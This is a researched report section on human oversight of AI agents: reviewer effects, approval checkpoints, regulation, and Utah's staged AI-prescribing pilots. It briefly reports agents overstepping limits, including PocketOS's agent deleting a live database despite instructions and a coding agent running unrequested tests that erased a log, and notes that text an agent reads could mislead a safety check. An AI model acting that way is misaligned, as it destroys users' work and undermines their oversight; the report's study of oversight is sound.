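Overcompensation means taking greater risks because of the added protection. Suppose a second reviewer cuts the share of bad orders that get through from 30% to 9%. If the company then raises the agent's spending limit from £3,000 to £10,000, and losses grow in proportion, the expected loss is the same as before the second reviewer was added. This may be a reasonable trade-off, since the company can now delegate larger purchases, as long as it doesn't believe it has also become safer.

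Sagan explains how harm could arise, but not how often it does. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding guards to a security system, and the results supported two of the three mechanisms, including common-mode errors. A simulation built on Sagan's hypotheses can show that they are coherent, but real guards might behave differently. Yellman argues that an earlier article in the same journal overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004), a reply to Sagan, accepted the central point that guards affect one another's performance and so can't be treated like spare parts. Bunn added that the same problem arises almost anywhere people decide how many staff to assign to a safety-critical task.

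### When a second reviewer adds protection

A second reviewer is most likely to help if they have different information from the first, make their judgement before learning the first reviewer's, and feel personally responsible for the result. The evidence is stronger for some of these conditions than for others.

The best evidence for giving a second reviewer different information comes from the students in the flight simulator. Those with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed 3%. A second reviewer who worked from the instruments alone would have caught most of what the first one missed. But students without the aid did worse across all events combined, so an unaided reviewer is more useful alongside an aided one than in place of one.

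The students who followed the aid's wrong recommendations had accurate instruments in front of them, so making another source available isn't enough. In the chair example, the second reviewer should read the manager's original message and the supplier's own page before seeing the agent's summary, if they see it at all.

One reason for judging first is anchoring, the tendency of the first figure or opinion in a discussion to pull later ones towards it. In the coin-flip trial, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a side in 77% of decisions. In the 38 cases where the analyst had already taken a side, analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% when it agreed. Having a prior opinion therefore gave only partial protection. One analyst spent more than 40 minutes reading the material and writing a plan, then replied "Okay, let use you recomendation"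 when the agent objected.

Reviewers should therefore record their judgement before they see anyone else's. They may still change their minds, sometimes rightly, but the disagreement will be on record and somebody can ask what changed. Herdagdelen and colleagues also suggest that agents could ask for the user's view first or give the strongest argument for each option. These remedies are plausible, but the trial did not test them, and the hospital study had too few independent checks to provide the missing evidence.

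If the second reviewer sees only orders that the first has approved, they already know the first verdict. The simplest way to keep it secret is to send every order to both reviewers. With the error rates used earlier for the manager, the first reviewer rejects about 8% of orders. At £5 a review, sending those to the second reviewer as well would add about 41p to the average cost of an order.

Personal responsibility seems to help only when people feel it. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had airline pilots fly simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable for their performance. Telling them this made no significant difference, but pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the researchers had told them, checked the automation against other instruments more often and made fewer errors. This doesn't prove that feeling accountable made them careful, because careful pilots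 may be more inclined to feel accountable.

Similarly, in the hospital study, when nurses chose to do a double-check that policy did not require, the odds of an error were about 29% lower than with a single check. Those nurses may already have been more conscientious, or may have asked for help because they had a specific doubt. Either way, a rule that two people must sign, like the one the EU's AI Act sets for some biometric identifications, can secure a second signature much more easily than it can get the second person to form their own judgement.

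## When does extra human review help?

People can improve an agent's work, especially when they tell it something it had no way of finding out. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), 99 people worked with an agent built on GPT-4o on tasks they knew about or needed done. They planned trips, wrote related-work sections of research papers, and analysed tables of data. Across 50 tasks of each type, the joint result beat what an agent produced alone from the same request in 86% of the trips, 66% of the related-work sections and 74% of the analyses.

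Much of that gain probably came from people sharing their preferences rather than catching errors. An agent planning a trip alone has only the opening request, but a person working with it can mention halfway through that they hate museums. In the chair purchase, the manager could add, before anyone orders, that the chairs must be returnable.

People in this study could also step in whenever they liked. In 70% of comparisons, professionals preferred this to a version in which they and the agent had to take turns. This is weak evidence against fixed checkpoints, at least for work in which no single action is dangerous.

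### Knowledge the agent lacked

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system whose orchestrator can assign steps to the user as well as to other agents. On 162 questions that required web browsing, reading files and writing code, the agents answered 30.3% correctly on their own. When they could ask a user who had notes on how to solve each question, they answered 51.9% correctly, and the agents asked for help in only 10% of tasks.

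The "users" in this test were AI models simulating people, so the test is weak evidence about whether real people would be attentive. The agents also got more help than the 10% figure suggests. The simulated user commented on the plan before work began, and gave the final answer itself in 18% of tasks, when the agents had failed to produce one. It also accidentally revealed the correct answer in about 6% of the tasks that the agents did answer.

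In the experiment, giving the simulated user extra information helped more than making it more capable. A simulated user that ran on the same model as the agents but had the notes raised success to 51.9%, while a more capable model without the notes raised it to 42.6%.

There is similar evidence from real developers. *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025) observed 19 of them using a coding agent on 33 open issues, such as bugs and feature requests, in software they had worked on before. Leaving out four issues that they dropped for unrelated reasons, they solved 55%. Success varied with how they worked:

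| What the developer did | Issues solved when they did | Issues solved when they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the agent the issue in pieces, not all at once | 83% | 38% |
| Supplied their own knowledge of the code | 64% | 29% |
| Wrote some of the code | 79% | 33% |
| Tested or debugged by hand | 53% | 60% |

The last row separates checking from other kinds of human involvement. Developers who tested the agent's work by hand did no better than those who didn't, while those who contributed knowledge or code did much better.

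The numbers are small, and the developers chose how to work. They may test by hand because something is already going wrong, which would make testing look useless even if it helps. Such choices are less likely to explain the advantage of working in pieces. One developer reported handing over self-contained issues whole and guiding the agent through the more complicated ones. If others did the same, the issues handled in pieces had better results despite being harder.

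Yan and colleagues cite experiments on models alone that fit this pattern. Outside feedback, including comments written by people, helped models repair code, and better feedback helped more. Models that tried to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback did not become more accurate.

### Plans that people improved and plans they spoiled

Giving people more control doesn't reliably improve the outcome. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments on supervising agents, with 248 people and six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying off a credit card and booking flights. The agent, built on GPT-3.5, wrote a plan and then carried it out one action at a time. Some people could edit the plan, some could approve or change each action, and others could do both or neither. Three of the six plans had faults.

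Letting people edit the agent's plans improved one of the three faulty plans and made all three sound ones worse. In the one that improved, the agent had put two currency exchanges into a single step, and it then carried out only one of them. Nobody who had to accept that plan got the right result, compared with about 12% of those who could edit it. On an alarm-changing task where the plan was already correct, editing cut the success rate from about 92% to 79%.

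If all plans were like those two, letting people edit them would raise the overall success rate only if more than about 54% of the plans were faulty. The exact figure means little because it comes from the two tasks where editing had the clearest effects, but the case for reviewing plans depends heavily on how often they are wrong.

Reviewing each action clearly helped on one task, a trip to Japan. The plan was fine, but the agent then tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request, a mistake that reviewing the plan could not have prevented. About 5% of people got the right result when the agent acted by itself, compared with 23% when they could step in.

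Across all six tasks, the success rate was 54% with no human involvement and 56% when people could change both the plan and the actions, which is not a reliable difference. Few people recognised the faulty plans. Among those who couldn't edit, between 79% and 97% trusted each faulty plan.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that people are willing to object, but this experiment shows that such objections can be mistaken. The participants were online workers using an unfamiliar editor with strict rules about how to divide a plan into steps, so the format may have caused some of the damage. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models. Better agents write fewer faulty plans, so needless edits should become a larger share of all edits, but better agents may also be able to recover from clumsy edits.

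### When the risk score was wrong

The best evidence that professionals can catch a machine's errors in real work comes from a child-abuse hotline. Staff there decide which reports to investigate with the help of an algorithm that scores the risk to the child. For a time, some of the scores they saw were wrong. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that staff were less likely to follow the algorithm's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

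Staff could do this because they had information that the score did not reflect. Some of the errors came from miscalculating a family's earlier contact with child-welfare services. *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* (2020), summarizing the research, explains that staff could look up the correct history in their own data systems. The person taking the call could therefore see a family's long history even if the score was low. Staff also drew on their experience and on information from outside the algorithm.

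The students in the flight simulator also had accurate instruments, but most of the time they still followed the automated aid. The difference may be that hotline staff had to consult the records as part of their job, whereas the students could complete a task without checking their instruments. If so, a purchasing manager is more likely to notice the return terms when placing an order normally involves opening the supplier's page.

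The study is limited evidence for human review. Staff followed wrong scores less often, but they still followed some. The study also compared their decisions with a corrected estimate of risk, which can still be wrong about a particular child.

### Can people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two, people or AI, did better alone. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, summarise this as teams doing worse than either people or AI alone, which is a stronger claim than the results support.

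When people were better than the AI at a task, the two together tended to do better than either alone. When the AI was better, adding a person tended to make the results worse than the AI's alone. These losses were mostly in tasks that involved making a decision, and the results were more promising in tasks that involved creating something.

Simple arithmetic explains why a weaker reviewer can reduce accuracy. If an agent is right with probability p, a reviewer with catch rate c and false-stop rate f makes the decisions more accurate only if:

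(1 − p) × c > p × f

With the manager's earlier rates of 70% and 5%, a review improves accuracy only if the agent is right less than about 93% of the time. As agents improve, reviewers need to get better at telling good work from bad to avoid lowering accuracy.

Accuracy is often the wrong measure for a checkpoint, though, because some mistakes cost far more than others. With 5% of orders bad, the manager stops 3.5 bad orders in every hundred and wrongly rejects 4.75 good ones, which makes the decisions less accurate overall. But the bad orders he stops would have wasted £9,940, and redoing the good ones costs £190. So a person who is a poor partner by the standard of these experiments can still be well worth having just before an expensive, irreversible action.

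The experiments are also dated. Most gave people a single prediction or suggestion to accept or reject, and the AI systems were much weaker than today's. People now outperform AI alone on fewer tasks, so the conditions under which people and AI together beat either one alone are probably rarer. But however capable the agent is, a manager can still help by telling it something it doesn't know, such as that nobody has measured the meeting room.

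### Where to spend a second reader

Breast cancer screening provides unusually strong evidence about where an extra reviewer helps. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. A randomised trial of about 106,000 women compared this with a system in which AI scored each scan for risk. Scans with the highest scores went to two radiologists and the rest to one.

Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...*. Screening with the AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% under standard double reading, and produced no more false alarms. Earlier results from the trial showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload. That works out at about 1.1 readings per scan instead of two, so around one scan in eight had a second reader.

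A higher detection rate isn't always a benefit, because screening can also find slow-growing cancers that would never have caused harm. A stricter test is how many cancers appear between screenings. These were 12% less common in the AI group, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The trial shows that a hospital can drop the second reader for most scans without detecting fewer cancers, if it has a good way of choosing which scans still get one. For example, if the riskiest tenth of cases contained 80% of the errors a second reviewer would catch, reviewing only those cases would keep 80% of the benefit with a tenth of the work. But sorting the scans may not explain the whole improvement, because the software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine, and the trial can't separate the two effects.

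It also doesn't show that people can be left out. A radiologist read every scan, and the AI determined only whether another one did.

The result also doesn't transfer easily to agents. Developers can test a cancer score against very large numbers of past scans with known patient outcomes, but they have no comparable record for most agents' actions. A scan contains the evidence its reader needs, while the danger in an agent's action may depend on something it did an hour earlier. An agent's mistake can also make its next action harder to judge, whereas misreading one scan doesn't affect the next. And a radiologist who is unsure can ask for another test, but the person at an agent's checkpoint may have only one chance to prevent a deletion.

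The nearest equivalent in the research on agents is probably Magentic-UI's "action guard". Developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never reversible. In effect, scrolling a page needs no approval and uploading a file always does. For actions in between, such as clicking a button, an AI model decides whether to ask the user. The guard sorts actions by how hard they would be to undo, not by how likely they are to be wrong, so it doesn't need a reliable risk score. It also means that users may have to approve many safe uploads.

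### Is knowing more enough?

When extra review helped, the reviewers tended to have information the system lacked, a small number of important decisions to make, time to look, and the power to stop or change the action. Some also found out later when they had been wrong. Each of these seems to help, but in some cases reviewers had one of these advantages and still missed the error.

A reviewer's knowledge helps only if they act on it. Mozannar and colleagues also tested Magentic-UI with 12 real users, asking them to find out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. One user noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, then added "I'm just gonna trust it". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues analysed errors in the same kind of session and report that ten of the 12 attempts at this question ended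 with a wrong answer.

### Few decisions, and the right ones

Most people want an agent to ask before important actions but not before minor ones. Magentic-UI's users supported approvals for payments, emails and subscriptions, but half thought it unnecessary to approve an item before it went into a shopping basket. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* recommends that developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

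Asking a person rarely and at the right moment still doesn't guarantee a good answer. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on dark patterns, which are website designs that manipulate users, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Each of 22 people did eight tasks alone and supervised recordings of OpenAI's Operator agent doing eight others. Averaged over the 16 designs, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time when working alone and 85% when supervising. According to the paper's text, supervision helped with 14 designs, but its results show an improvement for ten, no change for four and a worse result for two.

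That comparison is with people working alone, so it doesn't show whether supervision improved on the agent working alone. In separate tests without a supervisor, Operator avoided 11 of the 16 manipulations. On the other five, it stopped and asked the user what to do, as a well-designed checkpoint should. With those five designs, supervisors avoided the manipulation 54% of the time on average, compared with 33% for people working alone. Nearly half of the supervisors therefore gave the wrong answer even though the agent had asked at the right time.

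Each of these percentages comes from only about a dozen people, so the figures are rough. People also find these designs hard to resist, such as a site that requires registration before it can be used. People are used to registering, so they may not have seen anything wrong with it.

Supervising also narrowed what people looked at. Several people focused only on the item the agent had chosen and never saw the alternatives. They reported noticing manipulation slightly less often than when they worked alone, even though they avoided it more often.

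### Time to look, and something worth looking at

A reviewer can spend plenty of time on the work and still not test the part that is broken. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work contained silent defects, meaning faults that produce no error message. They ran tests and inspected the output but never produced the evidence that would have exposed the fault. Some misread the evidence they had. The reviewers' confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

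A better interface can speed up review without making it more accurate. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people a new interface for checking an agent's answers. Participants found errors faster than with the old one, but their accuracy didn't meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. The study may have been too small to detect a modest gain in accuracy, but the increase in misplaced confidence is still worrying because a confident reviewer has less reason to check again.

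The kind of information displayed seems to matter more than the amount. In an earlier round with another 12 people, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three ways of summarising an agent's work. People found the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process, and the most with a summary of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

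A list of the four conditions would therefore help the manager buying chairs more than an account of how thoroughly the agent had searched. An entry such as "returnable: not checked" shows the manager what still needs checking. A record of three hundred web pages visited makes the work seem careful and may keep the manager from noticing that nobody opened an important page.

### The power to stop an action

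Human review requires the power to prevent an action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* argues that people need to be able to inspect the evidence, change the plan, pause the work, cancel the agent's access and restore a safe state. An "approve" button alone doesn't let them do any of these things.

*Why AI Agents Still Need You* shows why developers need to be able to stop an agent quickly. One developer was reading a test log when the agent started new tests that nobody had asked for, which deleted the log. Developers seemed aware of this danger, as they stopped the agent early in 39% of responses with more than three actions, compared with 9% of those with three or fewer.

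The people supervising Operator also often ended a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms and conditions without scrolling through them. This protected them from some manipulations that they hadn't recognised. The policy is sensible when little is lost by stopping, but it would cause many needless interruptions at a company whose agents do thousands of harmless unexpected things a day.

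Being able to intervene more often doesn't make people better at judging when to intervene. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could review each of the agent's actions substituted their own choice 445 times. This helped a great deal on the Japan trip task but didn't reliably improve results across the six tasks.

### Learning from mistakes

Feedback is the feature with the least direct evidence. None of these experiments tested whether people supervised better after learning what they had missed, though it is plausible that they would. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that software developers did little live monitoring. Instead, they set up agents beforehand to prevent mistakes they had learned to expect, revised plans with the agents before work began, and reviewed the results afterwards.

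People don't always learn the most protective lesson from a failure, however. Mittal and colleagues asked experienced users what they would change after different kinds of failure. Among those who had experienced the failure, the most common answer (36%) was to change the agent's instructions. Those who had only imagined it were more likely to suggest restricting the agent's permissions. People who had experienced the failure may have found that better instructions are quick and usually work. But PocketOS's agent deleted the live database despite having explicit instructions.

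People also learn from feedback only about the mistakes they discover. A manager stuck with twenty non-returnable chairs will probably check the return terms next time. But if the agent also sent the supplier a file containing the company's card details, the manager may never find out, and would then approve the next file just as readily.

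## What laws and companies require

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act is probably the best-known legal rule on human oversight of AI. It covers systems the Act classes as high-risk, including AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants would probably fall under it, but one that buys office chairs would not.

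The rule was due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that came into force six days earlier postponed it to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review. For AI built into products such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for European leasing companies.

### What an overseer must be able to do

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the amended text. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, a high-risk system must enable the people overseeing it to:

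- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it in a safe state.

Article 14 requires that people be able to step in, but it doesn't generally require them to approve actions beforehand. Oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. A company could probably comply with a few checkpoints, live monitoring or both.

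The law doesn't specify what share of errors human overseers must catch, either. A stop button is useful in a run that lasts eleven days, but PocketOS's agent finished its deletion in about nine seconds, which left little time to press one. An overseer can reverse an output only if someone has already set up a way to undo it.

Knowing about automation bias also protects people only weakly. In the flight-simulator research, training people about it only partly helped. A company could give its reviewers a good course on automation bias, and they could still miss what an agent has left out.

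The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate.

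The word "separately" matters most in that rule, because a second person who makes the same mistakes as the first adds little protection. But independence is hard to enforce. In the hospital study, only 1% of the doses that required a double-check received an independent one.

### Singapore's framework for agents

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Singapore's government launched guidance written specifically for AI agents. It recommends technical and other measures to organisations that deploy agents, according to the Ministry of Digital Development and Information's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Unlike the AI Act, the guidance isn't legally binding.

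FutureCIO, a technology news site, lists two relevant recommendations. Organisations should first limit an agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data. They should also make people "meaningfully accountable" by defining significant checkpoints that require human approval.

In the chair purchase, the payment is significant enough to need a checkpoint, but opening a web page is not. A company with many agents should also estimate how many approval requests its list of significant actions would produce. If a reviewer can properly judge 20 requests a day, a list that produces 200 will bring back approval fatigue, even if every action on it sounds important.

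### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Ben Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments. Green's criticism can be set out in five steps:

1. A government wants to use an algorithm that makes serious mistakes.
2. A policy allows this on condition that a person oversees the results.
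3. People are mostly unable to find and correct the mistakes.
4. The oversight therefore makes the algorithm look acceptable without making it safe.
5. When the algorithm harms someone, the blame shifts to the reviewer and away from the people who built it or chose to use it.

The third step is often but not always true. The child-abuse hotline staff are a partial exception, because they could look up a family's history themselves. The fourth step is harder to test. It matters most if the government would have fixed or abandoned the algorithm without a reviewer to point to. Some governments might instead have used the same algorithm with nobody overseeing it.

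Green argues that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works. He wants the public to be able to review both first. He doesn't propose handing the decisions to algorithms. For AI agents, some of the evidence that oversight works could come from planting errors and checking whether reviewers catch them.

The case for making a person or company legally responsible for an agent's actions is still strong. An agent can't pay damages or lose a licence, so without a responsible party, the people it harms may have nobody to claim from. Liability also gives whoever deploys the agent a reason to limit what it can do before it starts.

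Neither benefit requires the responsible person to approve every step. It is unfair to blame a junior reviewer with forty requests to clear for harm caused by an agent whose permissions someone else chose. The person who chose the permissions is usually the better person to hold responsible, because they could have prevented the harm.

Some companies now make a similar distinction. The Next Web's article on Amazon's doubts about human review reports that IBM wants human accountability at every stage of AI development, and has warned that putting humans in the loop amounts to "liability laundering". At Amazon, each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which employee it acted for. When an agent's script causes an outage, whoever deployed the agent is responsible, even if nobody approved the script.

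### Did Amazon require senior sign-off?

In March 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require junior and mid-level engineers to have more senior engineers approve their AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026) writes in *‘Proceed with caution’* that the newspaper cited an email from Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president. Amazon denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools.

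Amazon confirms one new human check. It introduced mandatory peer review for access to production systems, the ones customers rely on, after a December 2025 fault in a tool that its cloud customers use to track their costs. Amazon blamed the fault on misconfigured access controls, not AI.

Amazon's retail business reportedly went further, setting stricter rules for about 335 critical systems for 90 days, according to internal documents described in Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*. Engineers had to get additional approvals, document their changes and pass automated reliability checks. The rules followed two outages in early March, in which Amazon reportedly lost about 120,000 and 6.3 million orders, respectively. Treadwell called the measures "controlled friction" and acknowledged that safeguards for generative AI were not fully established,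 according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026).

These accounts can be reconciled, because a rule that covers every change to a critical system isn't specifically about AI tools, even if problems with AI-assisted changes helped prompt it. The sign-off rule itself is still disputed, so Amazon is not a confirmed example of a company that requires sign-off.

Amazon says only one of the retail incidents involved AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon describes the cause as unrelated to AI, which seems inconsistent with that account. A person was already in the loop and acted on the bad advice. A second person might have caught the error by checking whether the wiki was current, but probably not by reading the same advice. Amazon also concedes that the error spread further than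 its systems should have allowed. Limiting how much one engineer's change can affect would have helped even if nobody spotted the bad advice.

Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, doubts that people who repeatedly approve agents' actions can keep doing it well. The Next Web quotes his prediction that they will start well, then do "an okay job", and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who respond to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. This is his opinion and not a measurement, but it fits research on browser warnings and rare errors.

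Brandwine's view is compatible with extra review of critical systems, as long as changes to those systems are much rarer than agents' individual actions. But if AI tools greatly increase the number of changes, the people approving them could tire in the same way.

### Alternatives to approving every step

Amazon's cloud business gives its own customers similar advice. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* warns that sending every action to a person produces rubber-stamping, and recommends sorting actions by risk:

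| Type of action | Review that AWS recommends | Example from the chair purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Reading only | None | Opening a supplier's page |
| Low-risk changes | Approval by one person | Saving a shortlist to a shared folder |
| Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders | Stricter approval, by one or more people | Paying for the chairs |

The middle row could still produce far too many approval requests. A coding agent may edit hundreds of files in a session, and asking someone to approve each low-risk edit would recreate the problem the tiers are meant to solve.

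AWS suggests standing approvals, which let similar actions go ahead without a new request. The manager might approve any reorder of model K from the same supplier up to £500 a month. The person then makes the judgement when writing the rule, so AWS says each approval should cover a specific command or resource and be easy to revoke. It advises against approving a whole type of operation without limits. Many Claude Code users had done roughly that by allowing any Python program to run.

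A request for approval can also go unanswered. AWS recommends a time limit, after which the request passes to someone else or the system falls back on a safe default, usually blocking the action. If the default were approval, an action could go ahead unreviewed because a manager was away.

**Limits set in advance** don't depend on anyone's attention during the run. Amazon combines fixed rules against destructive actions, a maximum set of permissions for each agent, and narrower permissions generated for each task. These limits are hard to choose because employees want agents to have broad access, security teams want to restrict it, and permissions that are too narrow stop useful work. Brandwine has found that agents do much better when told why they can't do something, for example because it would disrupt a live system.

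**Reversible actions** give people time to find a mistake, but only help if somebody looks before that time runs out. Under Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, if PocketOS's data were deleted at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checked over the weekend, the deletion would become permanent at 6 p.m. on Sunday. Delays should therefore be longer than the longest period in which nobody is likely to notice a mistake.

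An automated check can handle routine actions and refer some of the rest to a person. In Claude Code's auto mode, the check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When it blocks one, Claude tries to find a safer way or asks the user. If Claude can't make progress, Claude Code returns to manual approvals after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, according to Anthropic.

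If the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of safe actions, a session with 5,000 safe actions would average 20 wrongful blocks. Those blocks alone could force the user to start approving actions in a session they might not have been following. The user would at least be new to the prompts, unlike the testers in Anthropic's trial who had already seen 50 or more.

Anthropic advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, which is easier if such changes are rare. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an article on Anthropic's website, describes customers who already reserve some actions for personal review. An engineer at Gusto checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his coding but personally checks the comments that Claude writes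 on colleagues' code. A manager at Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic selected these customers, so their accounts illustrate how people divide the work but don't show how much harm this prevents.

AWS and Anthropic disagree about how to sort the actions. AWS wants fixed rules to make the final decision, because text that an agent reads could mislead an AI model into rating a dangerous action as safe. Anthropic relies mainly on a model, although it designed the check never to approve certain actions, such as sending secrets outside the company. Fixed rules are reliable for detecting a payment above £500, but less reliable for detecting that a harmless-looking file contains the company's card details, because that depends on what the agent did earlier. Using fixed rules for the worst actions and a model for the rest seems better than using either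 alone.

### Staged review in Utah

A company can also start by reviewing everything, then review less as evidence accumulates. Utah is trying this with medical prescriptions. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an AI system examines photographs of a patient's face, asks about their health and prescribes creams for mild to moderate acne. Prescriptions for medicines that aren't applied to the skin go to a human clinician.

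ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, two doctors independently review and approve every prescription before it reaches the patient.
2. For up to 500 patients, the AI issues prescriptions directly and a doctor reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly.
3. After that, a doctor reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves a side effect or that the system has passed to a clinician.

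The first stage lasts at least four weeks and the second at least eight. To move on, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, said the second stage covers roughly the next 500 patients, according to KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*. It is unclear whether those 500 include the first 100.

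The pilot also makes the company answerable whether or not a doctor has reviewed a case. Under the Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla is fully responsible for monitoring and running the service, and its terms of service cannot disclaim liability for physical, medical or legal harm from the AI's output. An earlier Utah pilot, in which Doctronic renews existing prescriptions, drew criticism because its terms did disclaim liability, according to *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. The Nolla agreement partly answers Green's objection, because the company can't pass all the blame to the reviewing doctors.

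### What error rate could the samples detect?

If a share q of prescriptions is wrong, the chance that n randomly chosen cases include at least one wrong prescription is:

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

The same formula shows how much a clean record proves. If doctors review n cases and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n. Both calculations assume that errors are independent and that doctors recognise every one:

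| Cases reviewed | Highest error rate consistent with finding none | Chance of seeing an error that affects one case in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 5% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 400 | 0.75% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 63% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 95% |

The first 100 patients can therefore reveal common errors but not rare ones. A system that gave one patient in 1,000 a dangerous prescription would have a 90% chance of giving none in the first stage. If the second stage adds 400 patients, it would have a 67% chance of giving none in that stage either.

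The requirement of no serious adverse events also tests something different in each stage. In the first, two doctors can stop a dangerous prescription before the patient uses it, so meeting the requirement shows that the AI and the doctors are safe together. Only the second stage tests the AI prescribing alone. Some side effects may also take longer than eight weeks to appear.

The 95% agreement requirement is better at detecting a system that is often wrong. If doctors would agree with 90% of the AI's prescriptions in the long run, it has about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100. At 93% agreement, the chance is 29%. A good system with 97% agreement would still fail by bad luck about 8% of the time. But the requirement treats every disagreement equally, whether the doctor would have chosen a slightly stronger cream or thinks the patient has a different disease.

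Doctors may also agree because they have seen the AI's answer. The two doctors in the first stage work independently of each other, but both review the same AI-generated prescription, much as a second nurse might hear the first nurse's calculation. If reviewers recognise only a share c of errors, the highest error rate consistent with a clean record must be divided by c. With 400 clean cases, that rate rises from 0.75% to about 1.1% if doctors recognise 70% of errors, and to 5% if they recognise 15%.

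This also limits what the Doctronic results can show. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that doctors agreed with Doctronic's recommendations in most cases during the first five months. Nolla could get stronger evidence by having doctors write their own prescriptions for some patients before seeing the AI's.

In the third stage, the number of prescriptions doctors review matters more than the percentage. If Nolla issues 500 prescriptions a month, doctors review 50, and if they find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 6%. If it issues 10,000, they review 1,000, and finding no errors rules out a rate much above 0.3%. A fixed 10% sample therefore gives the least information when the service is small, and requiring a minimum number of cases would fix that.

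A monthly sample is also slow to reveal that the system has got worse. Suppose doctors review 100 cases a month and raise an alarm when they find three or more errors. If the error rate rises from 1% to 3%, they have a 58% chance of raising the alarm in the first month. If the rate stays at 1%, they will still raise a false alarm in about 8% of months.

Sampling also does little for patients outside the sample, since doctors who review 10% of prescriptions at random can correct at most about 10% of the wrong ones. Nolla partly makes up for this with weekly check-ins and by reviewing every reported side effect, which should find the errors that patients notice. The sample may be the only safeguard against other errors, such as a cream that doesn't suit a condition the AI failed to recognise. Relying on a sample is more acceptable for acne creams, which patients can stop using, than for surgery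 or deleting a database.

Another Utah pilot has stricter stages, perhaps because its patients face greater risks. Legion's system renews prescriptions and passes patients to a clinician if it detects warning signs such as suicidality or mania. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors review the first 250 requests before renewal and must agree with the system on more than 98% of them. They review the next 1,000 after renewal and must agree on more than 99% before the pilot moves to monthly random samples.

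Staged review works best when later cases resemble earlier ones. Acne patients have similar problems and the AI chooses from a limited range of treatments, so 500 reviewed cases are useful evidence about the next 500. Fixing 500 small bugs is much weaker evidence that a coding agent can safely move a live database, so its record should count only towards similar work with similar permissions. If the company replaces the model behind the agent, reviewers should go back to checking every case for a while, because the earlier results came from a different system.
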